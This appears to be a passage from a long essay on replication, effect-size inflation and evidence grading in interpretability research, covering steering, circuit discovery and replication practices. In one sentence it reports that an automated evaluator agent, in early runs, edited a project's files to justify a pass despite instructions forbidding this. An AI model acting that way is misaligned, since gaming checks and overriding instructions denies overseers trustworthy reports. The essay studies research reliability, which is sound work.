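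Steering at the line break had a strong effect, but only on the next word. In one Gemma set-up, the injected word, "around", opened 703 of 720 lines with steering and none without. With steering, 38 of the 720 lines ended in the injected rhyme sound, compared with 21 without.

The count behind that apparent small effect on the rhyme (p = 0.03) includes some lines that both began and ended with "around". Once Jacopin excluded lines in which the injected word appeared before the end, 4 such endings remained with steering and 20 without. Jacopin devised this recount after seeing the results, so it is less convincing than a test chosen in advance, but the original count was clearly a poor measure of planning. In the other three set-ups, steering changed the rhyme in 4 lines at most.

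One early result did weaken with more data from the same model. The first version of the paper reported that steering made Llama use the poem's natural rhyme less often. In the larger run, suppressing the features for that rhyme reduced its use from 61 of 540 lines to 41. The p-value of 0.048 was above the threshold of 0.0042 that Jacopin had set to account for twelve tests, and Jacopin reports that the drop did not replicate. But a real drop of about 4 percentage points would fit the data well. The 95% interval for the drop runs from almost zero to about 7 points, and it would probably be wider if it accounted for the lines coming from only three prompts.

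### What the smaller models leave open

Jacopin's method could have missed a plan. Anthropic's researchers started from a completed line and traced which features had led to its last word. The tracing tools were not available for Jacopin's transcoders, so Jacopin searched for features that directly promote rhyming words. This search would miss a plan stored in another form. The features that Jacopin suppressed were also inactive at the position where the intervention worked, so suppressing them there did not remove an existing plan.

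To avoid relying on features, Jacopin tried another method on Gemma 2 2B. He replaced the model's activations at the line break with those from a poem that differed up to that point only in the last word of the third line, which had a different rhyme. If Gemma stored its planned rhyme at the line break, the next line should have followed the other poem's rhyme. It did so in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin estimates that the test could have detected a rate of 1.4%. This is good evidence that Gemma's rhymes don't depend much on its activations at the line break. The other models did not rhyme reliably enough for the same test.

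Claude 3.5 Haiku is much larger than any of these models, and size may explain the difference. Jacopin reports that Hanna and Ameisen (2026) reproduced rhyme planning in Qwen3 models and argued that it emerges with scale, with the weakest signs of planning in the smallest models. Ameisen also worked on the original Claude study, so the confirmation is not fully independent. In Jacopin's own tests, the smaller of two Qwen3 models showed the larger effect in both comparisons, but all four effects were in the logit-only tier, so they provide little evidence about whether planning increases with size.

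The evidence for planning has therefore extended to some other models, but nobody has found the line-break effect in the small models that Jacopin tested. The closest comparison is the share of lines whose ending changed after steering at the line break, which was 70% in Claude and 5% in the Gemma set-up above, where 3% of lines had the injected rhyme sound anyway. However, the researchers found the features in different ways, and Jacopin counted any word with the right sound, not just the injected word. The probabilities of 0.48 and 0.85 can't be compared with the 70%, because they describe the next word, not the end of a line the model has yet to write.

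One rhyme result did hold up in a close repeat on the same model. Maar and others had steered many models using the difference between average activations, much like the flattery direction. When Jacopin repeated this on Llama 3.2 3B with their prompts and settings, rhyming fell from 60% to 30%, as they had reported. In Gemma 2 2B, the same method at a lower strength increased rhyming by 20 points. The drop in Llama was six poems, which implies a sample of 20. If the Gemma test was the same size, its increase was a net change of four poems, so the apparent reversal could easily be chance.

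## Other reasons a result comes back smaller

If one team reports that steering raises flattery by 24 percentage points and another measures 10, the winner's curse could explain the drop, but the second team may have used a different model, a different metric or too few prompts. Premises 3 and 4 cover only drops that occur because selection inflated the original estimate but not the repeat. To support these premises, researchers need a pattern that the other causes don't produce.

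The winner's curse predicts larger drops when the original sample was smaller. If the true effect is 10 points, significant estimates average about 24 points with 40 prompts per condition, 16 with 100 and 11 with 290. Large repeats on the same model, with the same method and fresh prompts, should then find drops of about 14, 6 and 1 points. None of the other causes below would produce a drop in such a repeat.

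| Cause | Large repeat: same model, same method, fresh prompts | How to identify the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's curse | Smaller, especially if the original sample was small | Compare the drops for small and large originals |
| The effect differs between models | About the same | Test both models on many prompts and see whether each gives a stable but different number |
| Several explanations fit equally well (non-identifiability) | About the same performance, perhaps from a different circuit | Add prompts and see whether the rival circuits still do equally well |
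| The original had no null baseline | About the same | Apply the method to a random direction or an untrained network |
| The repeat changed the metric or the code | About the same, once the original versions are back | Run both versions on the same prompts |
| The repeat was weak | About the same | Check whether the weak repeat's confidence interval includes the original estimate |

Several of these causes can act at once. Comparing small original studies with large ones is less conclusive when different teams ran them, because a team that uses few prompts may also skip other precautions, such as testing random directions.

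### A significant effect that disappeared

Asjad (2026), in *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, gives an unusually clean example, although it concerns what a language model writes rather than its internals. A decompiler turns a finished program back into readable code, but it can't recover the programmer's names for variables, so it makes up names like "iVar1", whose prefix indicates the variable's type. Asjad had a model suggest better names and scored how similar they were to the programmer's. To test whether the prefixes helped, Asjad swapped the made-up names within each function so the prefixes no longer carried any information.

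With 12 functions, the prefixes seemed to raise the score by 0.054 (p = 0.021), almost a third of the distance between chance and an acceptable synonym. With all 25 functions, including the original 12, the effect was −0.005 (p = 0.65), so the 13 new ones must have averaged about −0.06. In a separate set of functions, a prefix effect fell from 0.031 (p = 0.034) with 12 functions to 0.019 (p = 0.12) with 20, so the eight new ones averaged about zero.

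Asjad had committed in advance to reporting the larger samples, but a researcher who stopped at 12 functions could have published these two results, the only significant ones among six comparisons.

Another comparison suggests that chance played a part. Asjad compared the swapped names with names scrambled at random, and in the first set this gave −0.051 with 12 functions and −0.003 with 25. If the model happened to do badly on the swapped names in the first 12 functions, one comparison would come out too high and the other too low by the same amount, which is roughly what happened. But the two groups of functions may also really differ, because the published intervals imply a gap of nearly three standard errors between the first 12 and the other 13.

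### Effects that differ between models

Two networks can respond differently to the same intervention even if both measurements are exact. *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (2026) repeats its experiments on a network trained with a second seed. Some effects kept their sign and size, while others kept only their sign. In one design, for example, disabling a particular layer had an effect of 2.26 with one seed and 0.56 with the other. Another kind of effect mostly failed to replicate. The paper bases its main claims on the effects that kept their size.

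If a team had published only the 2.26, a repeat on the other network would have come out 75% lower. Testing both networks again on new text would show whether the difference between them is real.

Effects also vary from example to example within a model. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that steering moved 29% to 43% of test examples in the wrong direction, depending on the format of the prompts used to build the steering vector. For the six datasets that were hardest to steer, the share was around half. The average effect therefore depends heavily on the mix of examples, and a replication with a different mix could easily find a smaller effect.

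It is unclear what should count as the same finding in another model. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) proposes five "axes" along which a claim about a mechanism might carry over, and tests two of them on 1-back heads, which are components that attend mainly to the word fragment just before the current one.

| Axis | What two models would share | Result for 1-back heads |
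|---|---|---|
| Functional | A component that does the same job | Not tested, because Trott measured only where the heads attend |
| Developmental | The point in training when the component forms | Consistent |
| Positional | The component's layer, or its relative depth | Much less consistent |
| Relational | How the component interacts with others | Not tested |
| Configurational | The component's region or structure in the space of weights or activations | Not tested |

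Trott studied Pythia, a family of open models, in four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, using nine seeds of each size and 16 snapshots from each training run. In all four sizes, strong 1-back attention appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, and a single curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variation. The location of the attention heads varied more. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others.

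The 95% probably overstates the agreement, because any quantity that starts low and rises during training will fit a rising curve fairly well. Larger models also reached higher peaks of 1-back attention, but Trott tracked the strongest head in each model, and larger models have more heads to choose from.

A replication can fail because it looks for the wrong kind of match. If a network's 1-back head is in layer 4, a team that disables a head in layer 3 may find no effect even though the mechanism exists. Similarly, the role directions that reduced sycophancy were nearly at right angles to the purpose-built direction but had much of its effect, so they matched it in function but not in configuration. Trott considers a shared function the minimum for calling two mechanisms the same, and treats other kinds of match as additional evidence.

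### When several explanations fit equally well

Sometimes no amount of data can determine which explanation is right. Statisticians call this non-identifiability. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) demonstrated it in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* on a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

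The researchers found 85 circuits inside this network that each computed XOR perfectly on its own. They tried to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and found 45,543 valid interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000.

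These are toy networks, and real language models might be different. Networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer valid interpretations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. But the problem persisted in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Méloux and colleagues also consider the pragmatic reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. This is reasonable for someone who wants to reduce flattery, but less reassuring for someone who needs to know whether a second, hidden mechanism in the model can produce the same behaviour.

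Non-identifiability can make a replication look like a failure, though it doesn't inflate an effect by itself. Two teams may find circuits that work equally well but hardly overlap. In their paper on untrained networks, Méloux and colleagues cite a "hydra effect", in which disabling a component that seems important doesn't change the behaviour because the network produces it by another route.

More prompts can help separate this from sampling noise, which shrinks with more data. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and searched for a circuit with each set. With a more principled way of scoring connections, the four circuits overlapped at least as much as before, and sometimes more. Some of the disagreement in earlier work therefore came from a noisy scoring method.

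They also found that a model can use different circuits for different wordings of the same task. On a grammar task in GPT-2 small, the prompt templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between groups. Collecting more prompts would not make the two groups' circuits agree, because the model processes the groups differently.

This seems to conflict with the 2025 resampling study, in which Méloux and colleagues found that circuits from paraphrased prompts overlapped by 80% on average, compared with 56% for resampled data. Both results could be right, since the resampling study built each circuit from a whole dataset, while the template comparison used circuits for single prompts. The resampling study also didn't paraphrase the grammar task.

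### The dispute over group composition

Researchers have also disagreed about how small networks learn group composition. In one version of the task, the network receives two reorderings of five objects and has to find the single reordering that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Five objects can be reordered in 120 ways, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

In 2023, Chughtai and others concluded that the networks represent each reordering as a matrix and multiply the matrices. The matrices form an irreducible representation, a way of writing the reorderings as matrices that don't split into smaller independent blocks. In 2024, Stander and others studied the same kind of network and argued instead that neurons sort the reorderings into subsets called cosets, such as all those that move object 2 to position 4, and use the subsets to rule out wrong answers.

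Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found both patterns in every network they examined, but neither pattern fully explained how the neurons combine to produce an answer. In their account, each representation rearranges a small fixed set of vectors, and the neurons work with pairs of vectors from that set. This explains both patterns and why the networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another. The common one needs at least 25 neurons and the rare one at least 100.

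They tested these explanations by turning them into programs that prove a minimum accuracy for a network faster than trying every input. On 100 networks, the program based on cosets guaranteed 0% accuracy every time. The one based on their own account guaranteed close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for about half, so their account is also incomplete. A guarantee of 0% doesn't refute an explanation, because the program may rely on needlessly pessimistic assumptions.

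Ordinary experiments had not settled the question either. Stander's team had altered parts of the networks and measured the effects, and the results seemed to fit the coset account. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues made the same alterations to a network in which that account could not hold, and the results still seemed to fit it.

The winner's curse doesn't explain this dispute, which was about what the networks compute, not the size of an effect. Anyone can test a network on all 14,400 inputs, so its measured accuracy has no sampling error. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) attribute the dispute to differences in experimental method in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*. It seems at least as important that both earlier teams described real properties of the neurons but then claimed too much about the whole algorithm.

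Later theory supports part of the 2023 account. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that each neuron in a two-layer network converges towards a single irreducible representation. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) shows that such networks learn these representations one at a time. Neither result establishes that the networks multiply matrices as Chughtai and others proposed.

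### Changes to the measurement

Small technical choices can change a result even when the model and the prompts stay the same. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) reports that steering gave systematically different results when the model processed several prompts together instead of one at a time. The likely cause is that steering interacted with the filler added to make prompts in a batch equally long. A second team that didn't consider batching could find a smaller effect without knowing why.

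Sometimes nobody can tell which version produced the published number. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) retests directions that another researcher had released. The accompanying notebook formats the prompts in two ways and doesn't record which one the original used, so the paper reports results for both.

The choice of metric matters too. Lan and colleagues note that switching between probabilities and the raw scores behind them can change which components rank as most important. Ratios can be especially misleading. Researchers often score a circuit by

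unfaithfulness = |1 − (change in the circuit's output) / (change in the full model's output)|

where 0 is a perfect score. If the model's output changes by 0.50 and the circuit's by 0.54, the score is 0.08. If they change by 0.02 and 0.06, the gap is still 0.04 but the score is 2. Wu, Tonin and Cevher found that extremely poor scores often arise in this way, and not because the circuit is bad. A repeat that happens to include more prompts with small changes could make a good circuit look much worse.

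An exact repeat won't expose a missing null baseline. That takes a new comparison, such as the earlier ones with untrained networks.

A weak replication is harder to rule out as the cause of a smaller result when the original paper leaves out details. Jacopin points out that the study of rhyme planning in Claude gave no steering strengths or baseline probabilities, so anyone who repeats it has to guess them, and a bad guess could hide a real effect. Jacopin recommends that papers report the smallest effect their design could have detected, which helps readers distinguish evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence.

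### How much sampling noise matters

Sampling noise is arguably a minor problem in interpretability. An open model's weights never change, running more prompts is easy, and many effects are large. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compares ways of building a steering direction. The researchers split the questions at random five times, each time choosing the layers and steering strength on one part and measuring the effect on the other. Taking activations from a single final position, instead of averaging over the answer, raised steering success by 0.198 to 0.414 across three models. Even the smallest gain was more than seven standard errors from zero. Selection for significance could hardly inflate an effect that large, and testing on separate questions removed any inflation from lucky choices of settings.

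Directions can also be stable with fairly few examples. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reruns a steering experiment on Google's Gemma with directions built from up to 128 prompts instead of 32. None of the 33 reported results changed by more than 0.04, and 19 didn't change at all. This is good evidence that the directions had little noise, though it doesn't test for luck in the choice of evaluation prompts.

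The strongest evidence that noise matters comes from the search for circuits, where resampling the data changes which circuit a team finds. Méloux and colleagues also computed the importance of each connection in GPT-2 small exactly, without the usual fast approximation. The scores still varied from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of about half the mean.

Averaging over 100 independent prompts would reduce that to a standard error of 5%, so the instability probably comes mostly from the approximation and from connections close to the cutoff. The measured performance of the circuits was much steadier, with a standard deviation of about 12% of the average error rate. So noise in these studies affects which components a team identifies more than the size of the effect it reports.

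The winner's curse should therefore be weak for large steering effects in a single model. It could be strong for small effects and for rankings of many similar components, where modest errors determine what a team reports.

### Repeats on the same model

To measure the winner's curse directly, someone would have to repeat many published findings on the same models with fresh prompts, and compare the drops in effect size with the original sample sizes. Nobody seems to have published such a study.

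In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI evaluator that reruns interpretability research and tested it on 30 projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by humans. More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure. This high rate isn't evidence that effects shrink, because most of the failures were errors in running the code, such as missing packages, and the evaluator counted a project as failing if it found a problem in any of three runs.

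In one project, the replication gave a larger number than the original. An AI agent had reported a correlation of 0.66 between a circuit's outputs and the full model's, and the evaluator got 0.72. The agent had calculated its figure on only some of the examples. Bai and colleagues rightly treat this as a problem, since an unexplained choice of examples could just as easily have inflated the result.

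In the same-model repeats described earlier, Jacopin's repeat of a rhyming result in Llama matched the original, concept injection in Qwen had a slightly larger average effect with more concepts, and the effect of Hong's emotion steering reversed in a run that also differed in other ways. Together with the Gemma refusal experiment, these cases give no sign of a general tendency to shrink, but they are far too few to rule one out.

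Informal reports are more pessimistic. zroe1, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, describes having trouble replicating several well-received AI safety papers. One, according to the post, was mostly false and got impressive statistics only because of a very specific evaluation setup. That would be a measurement problem, which more prompts of the same kind would not fix. But people have less reason to write a post when a paper replicates without trouble, so anecdotes like this one don't meet the assumption in premise 4 that repeats reach readers whatever their results.

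## Replication practices and the case for and against them

Anecdotes about failed replications would matter less if interpretability researchers routinely repeated findings and published the results either way. Psychologists and medical researchers have developed several practices that help with this. Some keep luck out of published estimates, while others mainly catch bugs or missing baselines.

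| Practice | Effect on the winner's curse | Other failures it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring the final result on fresh prompts | Removes the luck that comes from choosing settings | Few, because the method stays the same |
| Preregistration | Limits choices made after seeing the data, but not the choice to publish | Unannounced changes of metric |
| Registered report | Also removes the choice to publish | Missing baselines, if reviewers ask for them in time |
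| Publishing null results | Brings the published average closer to the truth | Methods that work only in a few cases |
| Releasing the full grid of settings | Lets readers estimate the inflation and correct for it | Effects that exist at only one setting |
| Releasing code | Almost none | Bugs and undocumented steps |
| Independent replication on fresh data | Gives a new estimate without the original luck | Bugs and undocumented steps, if the team writes its own code |

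### How each practice works

The easiest practice is to choose the layer, strength and metric on one set of prompts, then measure the effect on a fresh set and report only that second result. In the flattery example, the team used 40 prompts to choose among 30 settings. Pooling those prompts with 290 fresh ones would give an estimated effect of about 12 points, when the true effect is 10.

This protection weakens if the team keeps testing new directions and reports only those that appear to work. If it tests five directions that have no effect, each on its own fresh prompts, there is a 12% chance that at least one will show a significant increase.

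Preregistration means publishing a dated plan before collecting the data. For a steering study, the plan would state the layer, strength, metric, judge, rules for excluding replies, and number of prompts. Fixing the number of prompts matters because a team that checks its results five times during data collection and stops as soon as they are significant raises its false positive rate from 5% to about 14%. Mahale's preregistered study of circuits shows that interpretability researchers can work this way.

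Preregistration is easier to fake in AI than in psychology. Psychologists usually register a plan before their participants arrive, but someone studying an open model can run the whole experiment in an hour, look at the result, and then register the plan. Even honest researchers may already know roughly what they will find. Having someone else write the confirmation prompts after the plan is public, or draw the concepts at random from a published list, would partly address this.

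A registered report also commits the journal to publishing the result. Rahal (2024), in *The Representativeness Heuristic Revisited*, recommends one that repeats studies 1 to 7 of a famous 1973 psychology paper by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. The main drawback is delay. If review takes several months, the model may be out of date before the experiment starts, so the format is better suited to claims that many people already rely on than to first discoveries.

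Publishing null results helps even if researchers publish only some of them. In the 40-prompt example, if teams published one in ten of the non-significant results, the published average would fall from 24 points to about 19. If they published half, it would fall to about 12, close to the true 10. This assumes that the published nulls are typical, and not chosen because they contradict a famous claim, as in the Proteus phenomenon.

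Releasing the full grid of settings lets readers correct a single study. They can apply the shrinkage formula to the settings, pulling the best one towards the average of all of them:

corrected estimate = m + (1 − s²/S²) × (b − m)

Here b is the best setting's estimate, m is the average over all settings, s is the standard error of each estimate, and S is the standard deviation of the estimates across settings. If S is smaller than s, the multiplier is zero. With 30 equally good settings, luck alone gives an S of about 9.6 points, the same as s, so the best setting's 30 points shrink to the average of 10. If S were 19.2, the settings would really differ and the multiplier would be 0.75. A best estimate of 50 points would then shrink only to 40. Readers who see only the best setting can't do this calculation.

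Independent replication is the most demanding practice. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that alignment research teams should try to break each other's results by default, and that institutions should reward verification at least as highly as discovery. Until a result has survived such testing, people should treat it as provisional, because a false sense of security could be catastrophic. This standard seems right for a deception probe that a company plans to rely on, but it would be excessive for every feature someone finds in a small model, and there are too few researchers to replicate them all.

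### Who repeats AI safety research

In January 2026, *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* announced plans for a team that would do nothing but replicate AI safety papers. It gives five criteria for choosing them:

- how much the paper shapes the way people talk about AI safety, including policy and company practice
- whether other important research depends on it
- whether it seems unlikely to replicate or generalise
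- how much time and money a replication would take
- how recent it is, since a replication within weeks is the most useful

The team planned to write its own code from the paper's description, because rerunning the authors' code can reproduce a number without showing that the effect is real. It would then look for missing baselines, undocumented limitations, and effects specific to one model family. If a replication failed, the team would contact the authors, and if nobody could explain the failure, it would publish what it had tried and say the implications were unclear. It expected most replications to conclude that "everything works and we found 0-2 extremely minor issues".

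Lan and colleagues mention Second Look Research, an organisation that aims to produce open-source replications of interpretability and AI safety work. It is probably the same team. The principles included plans for a summer fellowship, and *Summer AI Safety Opportunities at UChicago XLab*, a notice from a University of Chicago research group, describes a Second Look Fellowship for the summer of 2026. The contact was Zephaniah Roe, who had suggested founding such a team when posting as zroe1.

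In one replication from the fellowship, Dhoot repeated a study of whether Gemini models admit in their written reasoning that a hint influenced their answer, and found the same general pattern in 11 models from six families. Dhoot also changed how the questions were selected, which roughly halved one of the rates in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Undoing the change brought the rate close to the original figure, so the drop was not a failure to replicate. The study is about written reasoning, so it provides no evidence on whether findings about activations shrink.

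Other fields have cheaper ways to check findings that interpretability researchers could copy. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, describes the Replication Games, in which small groups of economists meet in person and reanalyse a published dataset under different assumptions. These events can show that a result depends on the original analysts' assumptions, but not that it arose by chance in the original data. Replication Research, a journal that reached its second volume in 2026, publishes both replications with new data and reanalyses of old data, and charges authors nothing.

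Machine learning conferences have concentrated on code. In 2019, NeurIPS combined a code submission policy, a reproducibility checklist and a challenge to reproduce accepted papers, as Pineau and colleagues describe. These measures make it easier to find out how a result was produced, but they provide little information about how many other results the authors could have reported.

### Reviewing that continues after publication

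Much of what researchers know about which results hold up is scattered across forum comments, chat servers and private messages. Lan and colleagues propose collecting it on one platform, where people could post replications, negative results and partial results too small for a paper. Contributors would get public credit, as programmers do on GitHub. The community would also use the platform to debate guidelines, such as requiring a particular test in every circuit study, and revise them as evidence came in.

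The proposal would also link each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it. If a claim about deception depended on a probe, and someone showed that the probe also worked on an untrained network, the platform would mark the claim as doubtful and alert anyone following it. This could help a lot with errors that spread from one paper to the next.

The platform's effect on the winner's curse is harder to predict. A place to post small null results would weaken the publication filter, but volunteers choose what to post, and if they mostly post surprising failures, they will create a new filter. Letting researchers register a repeat on the platform before running it could address this, because readers would see which repeats never produced a report. The platform also depends on active users, whom Lan and colleagues say they have not yet recruited.

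### Automated reruns

AI agents could do some of the checking that people don't have time for. MechEvalAgent, an evaluator built by Bai and colleagues, reruns a project's code and tests whether the findings extend to new examples or models. The agent that does the replication can't read the original report, so it can't copy the expected numbers. Another agent then compares the replication's results with the original ones.

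More than 90% of the 30 projects had reproducibility failures, and MechEvalAgent found that 80% failed at least one check of whether the claims, code and evidence were consistent. In one serious case, an AI-written report said that the evidence strongly supported a circuit that retained −4.2% of the model's performance. In another, disabling the supposedly important circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of disabling random components.

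Human experts found 87 failures in the same projects. MechEvalAgent found 67 of those and another 51 that the experts missed. The experts took 2.2 hours per project on average, while the system usually took under 30 minutes for AI-written projects and about an hour for human-written ones. Only one expert reviewed each project, and all three experts co-wrote the paper. When the system could read only the final report, its agreement with the experts fell from above 80% to about 45%.

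The failure rates are probably higher than the share of published work that is wrong. Most of the projects were AI-written, and counting a project as failed if it failed any of three runs would turn a 10% rate of false alarms into 27%. The system also made errors in favor of passing projects. In early runs, it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, although its instructions prohibited this.

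*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) reports that its replication agent, Faraday, failed to reproduce several results that the researchers were confident were sound. If 90% of papers are sound, and an agent reproduces 70% of the sound ones and 10% of the others, three quarters of the papers it fails to reproduce will be sound. A failed automated rerun is a good reason for a person to look at the paper, but weak evidence against it.

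To detect the winner's curse, agents would have to write new prompts, keep the model and settings fixed, and report the new effect size. A checklist could make the problem worse. MechEvalAgent flagged missing or weak statistical significance as one of the faults, and if authors respond by submitting only significant results, published estimates will be more inflated. Asking for a confidence interval would avoid this.

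### Whether a young field should adopt them

Lan and colleagues agree that interpretability benefited from starting without fixed standards, because nobody knew what a good experiment looked like. They think the field now has enough experience to agree on a few minimal requirements. Critics worry that even minimal requirements would discourage unusual ideas. That concern is reasonable if the rules apply to exploration, but most of these practices apply only to the final measurement, so a researcher can still try hundreds of odd interventions and then measure the best one on fresh prompts.

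A more fundamental objection is that some discoveries don't need statistics at all. In their 2024 essay *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic argue that observations can contain structure that is very unlikely to be an artefact of the measurement, and that seeing this structure is itself evidence.

A small sample can be enough when the pattern is clear. Suppose a feature is active on all of 20 random texts about bridges and on none of 20 random texts about other subjects. If its activity were unrelated to the subject, the chance of this match would be about 1 in 138 billion. Even a search through a million features would be very unlikely to produce such a match by luck.

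But the researcher has to choose the texts before seeing where the feature is active, because anyone who looks for a theme in the texts that activate a feature most strongly can nearly always find one. Even when luck is ruled out, a feature that picks out texts containing the word "bridge" may reflect nothing the model learned, as with Heap and colleagues' random networks. Qualitative work therefore needs a null baseline more than it needs a significance test.

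### Whether it would happen anyway

A commenter on the *Principles* post suggested that AI companies already replicate the safety research that matters, because they test any technique before adopting it. The post's author doubted this and replied that unpublished replications don't help anyone outside the companies. Companies do publish some. For example, Anthropic has described how its researchers recreated a model with a hidden objective from an earlier study, though they did this to provide a testbed for auditing methods rather than to check the size of an earlier effect. When a company tests a technique internally and drops it without publishing the result, the inflated estimate stays in the literature.

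Another commenter thought that results attract scrutiny once they become important enough, as happened with METR's graph of the length of tasks that AI models can complete. The reply was that by then much other research may already depend on them. When asked for a case where earlier replication would have helped, the post's author named a Redwood Research paper on adversarial training. Its authors later acknowledged that parts of their write-up had been misleading.

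Researchers have scrutinised interpretability results unevenly. Several groups retested Lindsey's work on introspection, and one person published a null result in *Emergent Introspection Does Not Replicate on Llama-3.1-405B*. The activation capping result has had much less attention, although it is easier to check. When a result is famous, researchers seem more likely to test whether it generalises to other models than to replicate it directly.

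### Whether replicators can be trusted

The *Principles* post compares looking for bad papers to looking for haunted houses, where investigators will come back with convincing stories whether or not ghosts exist. Its author thinks influential papers are rarely plainly wrong and are more often true in some sense but incomplete.

One of the post's own criteria, choosing papers that seem unlikely to replicate, can also make the field look less reliable than it is. Suppose 10% of papers have a serious flaw, and replicators are suspicious of 60% of the flawed papers and 15% of the others. If they test only the papers they suspect, 31% of those will be flawed, and readers may conclude that a third of the field is unreliable.

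Choosing suspicious papers to replicate is a sensible way to find errors, but estimating how often findings fail requires a random sample. Transparent Replications, a psychology project, chooses recent papers at random from leading journals for this reason. The estimate stays imprecise until many papers have been replicated. If 3 papers out of 12 failed, the 95% interval for the failure rate would run from 5% to 57%. An AI safety team could choose most papers for their importance and a few at random, and report the two groups separately.

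Replications are noisy too. A team that believes a published effect of 24 points and wants 80% power will use about 55 prompts per condition. If the true effect is 10 points, about 77% of such replications will find no significant effect. With 290 prompts per condition, one in five will still miss it. The estimates from those failed replications average about 5 points, so readers who hear only about the failures will think the effect is half its true size.

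A replication can also fail because the replicators lack practical knowledge. In the discussion below zroe1's post, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda distinguished results that are real but depend on fiddly details from results that are misleading or false, and worried that replicators would confuse the two. zroe1 mostly agreed, but pointed out that a fragile result becomes misleading if the paper claims more than the result's narrow conditions support. Replicators can reduce this confusion with little effort by contacting the authors before publishing a failure.

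### A minimum for a small team

A small team with one open model can remove most of the avoidable inflation without a journal or an outside organisation. It can explore freely, as long as it records every concept, setting and metric it tries. It then fixes one setting and one metric, posts a dated plan, and measures the effect once on new questions. It publishes the result with the full record, whatever the result is.

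The confirmation needs a control as well as an unsteered condition. One option that takes little compute is to steer each question with a different random direction of the same strength. This estimates the average effect of random steering as precisely as the main experiment estimates the effect of the chosen direction, but it can't show how often a single random direction would do as well as the chosen one.

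| Stage | Distinct questions | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration: 30 settings plus an unsteered condition | 40 | 1,240 |
| Confirmation: steered, unsteered and random directions | 290 | 870 |
| Total | 330 | 2,110 |

The computation takes little time. A model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each word fragment it processes. With 8 billion parameters and 300 word fragments per reply, 2,110 replies take about 10¹⁶ operations. A data-centre chip that sustains 10¹³ operations per second, a small fraction of what current chips can do, would need about 17 minutes. The judge model adds a similar amount if it is about the same size. Generating the replies on six models would take under two hours, plus the judging.

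The 290 questions are enough to detect a rise from 20% to 30%. If random directions caused half of that rise, the team would need about 1,250 questions per condition to show that the chosen direction does better. Those questions must be independent, and writing them is harder than running them. At two minutes each, 330 questions take 11 hours.

An outside check takes longer still. zroe1 estimated that a junior researcher could find out how solid a paper is in 10 to 25 hours, but a commenter who had tried to build on another safety paper said it took far more. A team that can't find anyone with that much time could give a colleague the written method without the results and ask them to compute a single number from new prompts.

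## Labels that say how far to trust a finding

Most people who read about a finding will never check it themselves. A confidence label attached to a claim gives them a short rating of how well the evidence supports it.

One grade per finding is too few, because evidence can be strong on one point and weak on another. A label could grade at least four things:

- whether the effect exists in the model that the researchers studied
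- how large it is
- what causes it
- its reach, or how far it extends to other models, concepts and settings

Suppose a team steers a model towards flattery, testing 2,000 prompts per condition, and the rate of flattery rises from 20% to 30%. The 95% interval for the rise is about 7 to 13 points, so the evidence for the effect and its size is good. But steering in random directions produces most of the same rise, so the evidence about its cause is weak. The team tested only one model, so the result is almost no evidence about other models. A single grade of "high" would suit the evidence that the effect exists but greatly overstate the evidence that it generalizes to other models.

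### How medicine grades evidence

Medical reviewers have used a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) for about two decades. More than 100 organisations have adopted it, including the World Health Organization. *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) explains how it works.

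The four levels are high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers then look for five kinds of problem and lower the grade by one level for a serious problem or two levels for a very serious one. The last column below gives possible counterparts in interpretability, which are not part of GRADE.

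| Reason to lower the grade | Example in medicine | Possible counterpart in interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Patients know which treatment they received | The team chose the layer and measured the effect on the same prompts |
| Inconsistency | Trials disagree and nobody can explain why | Steering works in some models and fails in others |
| Indirectness | The trials enrolled a different kind of patient | The experiments used small models, but the claim is about large ones |
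| Imprecision | The confidence interval is wide | The confidence interval is wide |
| Publication bias | Disappointing trials may be missing | The team left out directions that did nothing |

Reviewers can also raise a grade, mainly for observational studies, if the effect is large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely biases would have made it look smaller than it is.

Each outcome gets its own grade. In one of the handbook's examples, compression stockings on long flights cut the rate of symptomless blood clots from 10 in 1,000 passengers to 1 in 1,000, and this evidence is rated high. The stockings also reduced swelling by 4.7 points on a ten-point scale, with an interval from 4.5 to 4.9. This evidence is rated low because nobody had validated the swelling measurement and the people involved knew who was wearing stockings. A steering effect has a similar weakness if a single unvalidated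 judge model scores it, even on thousands of prompts.

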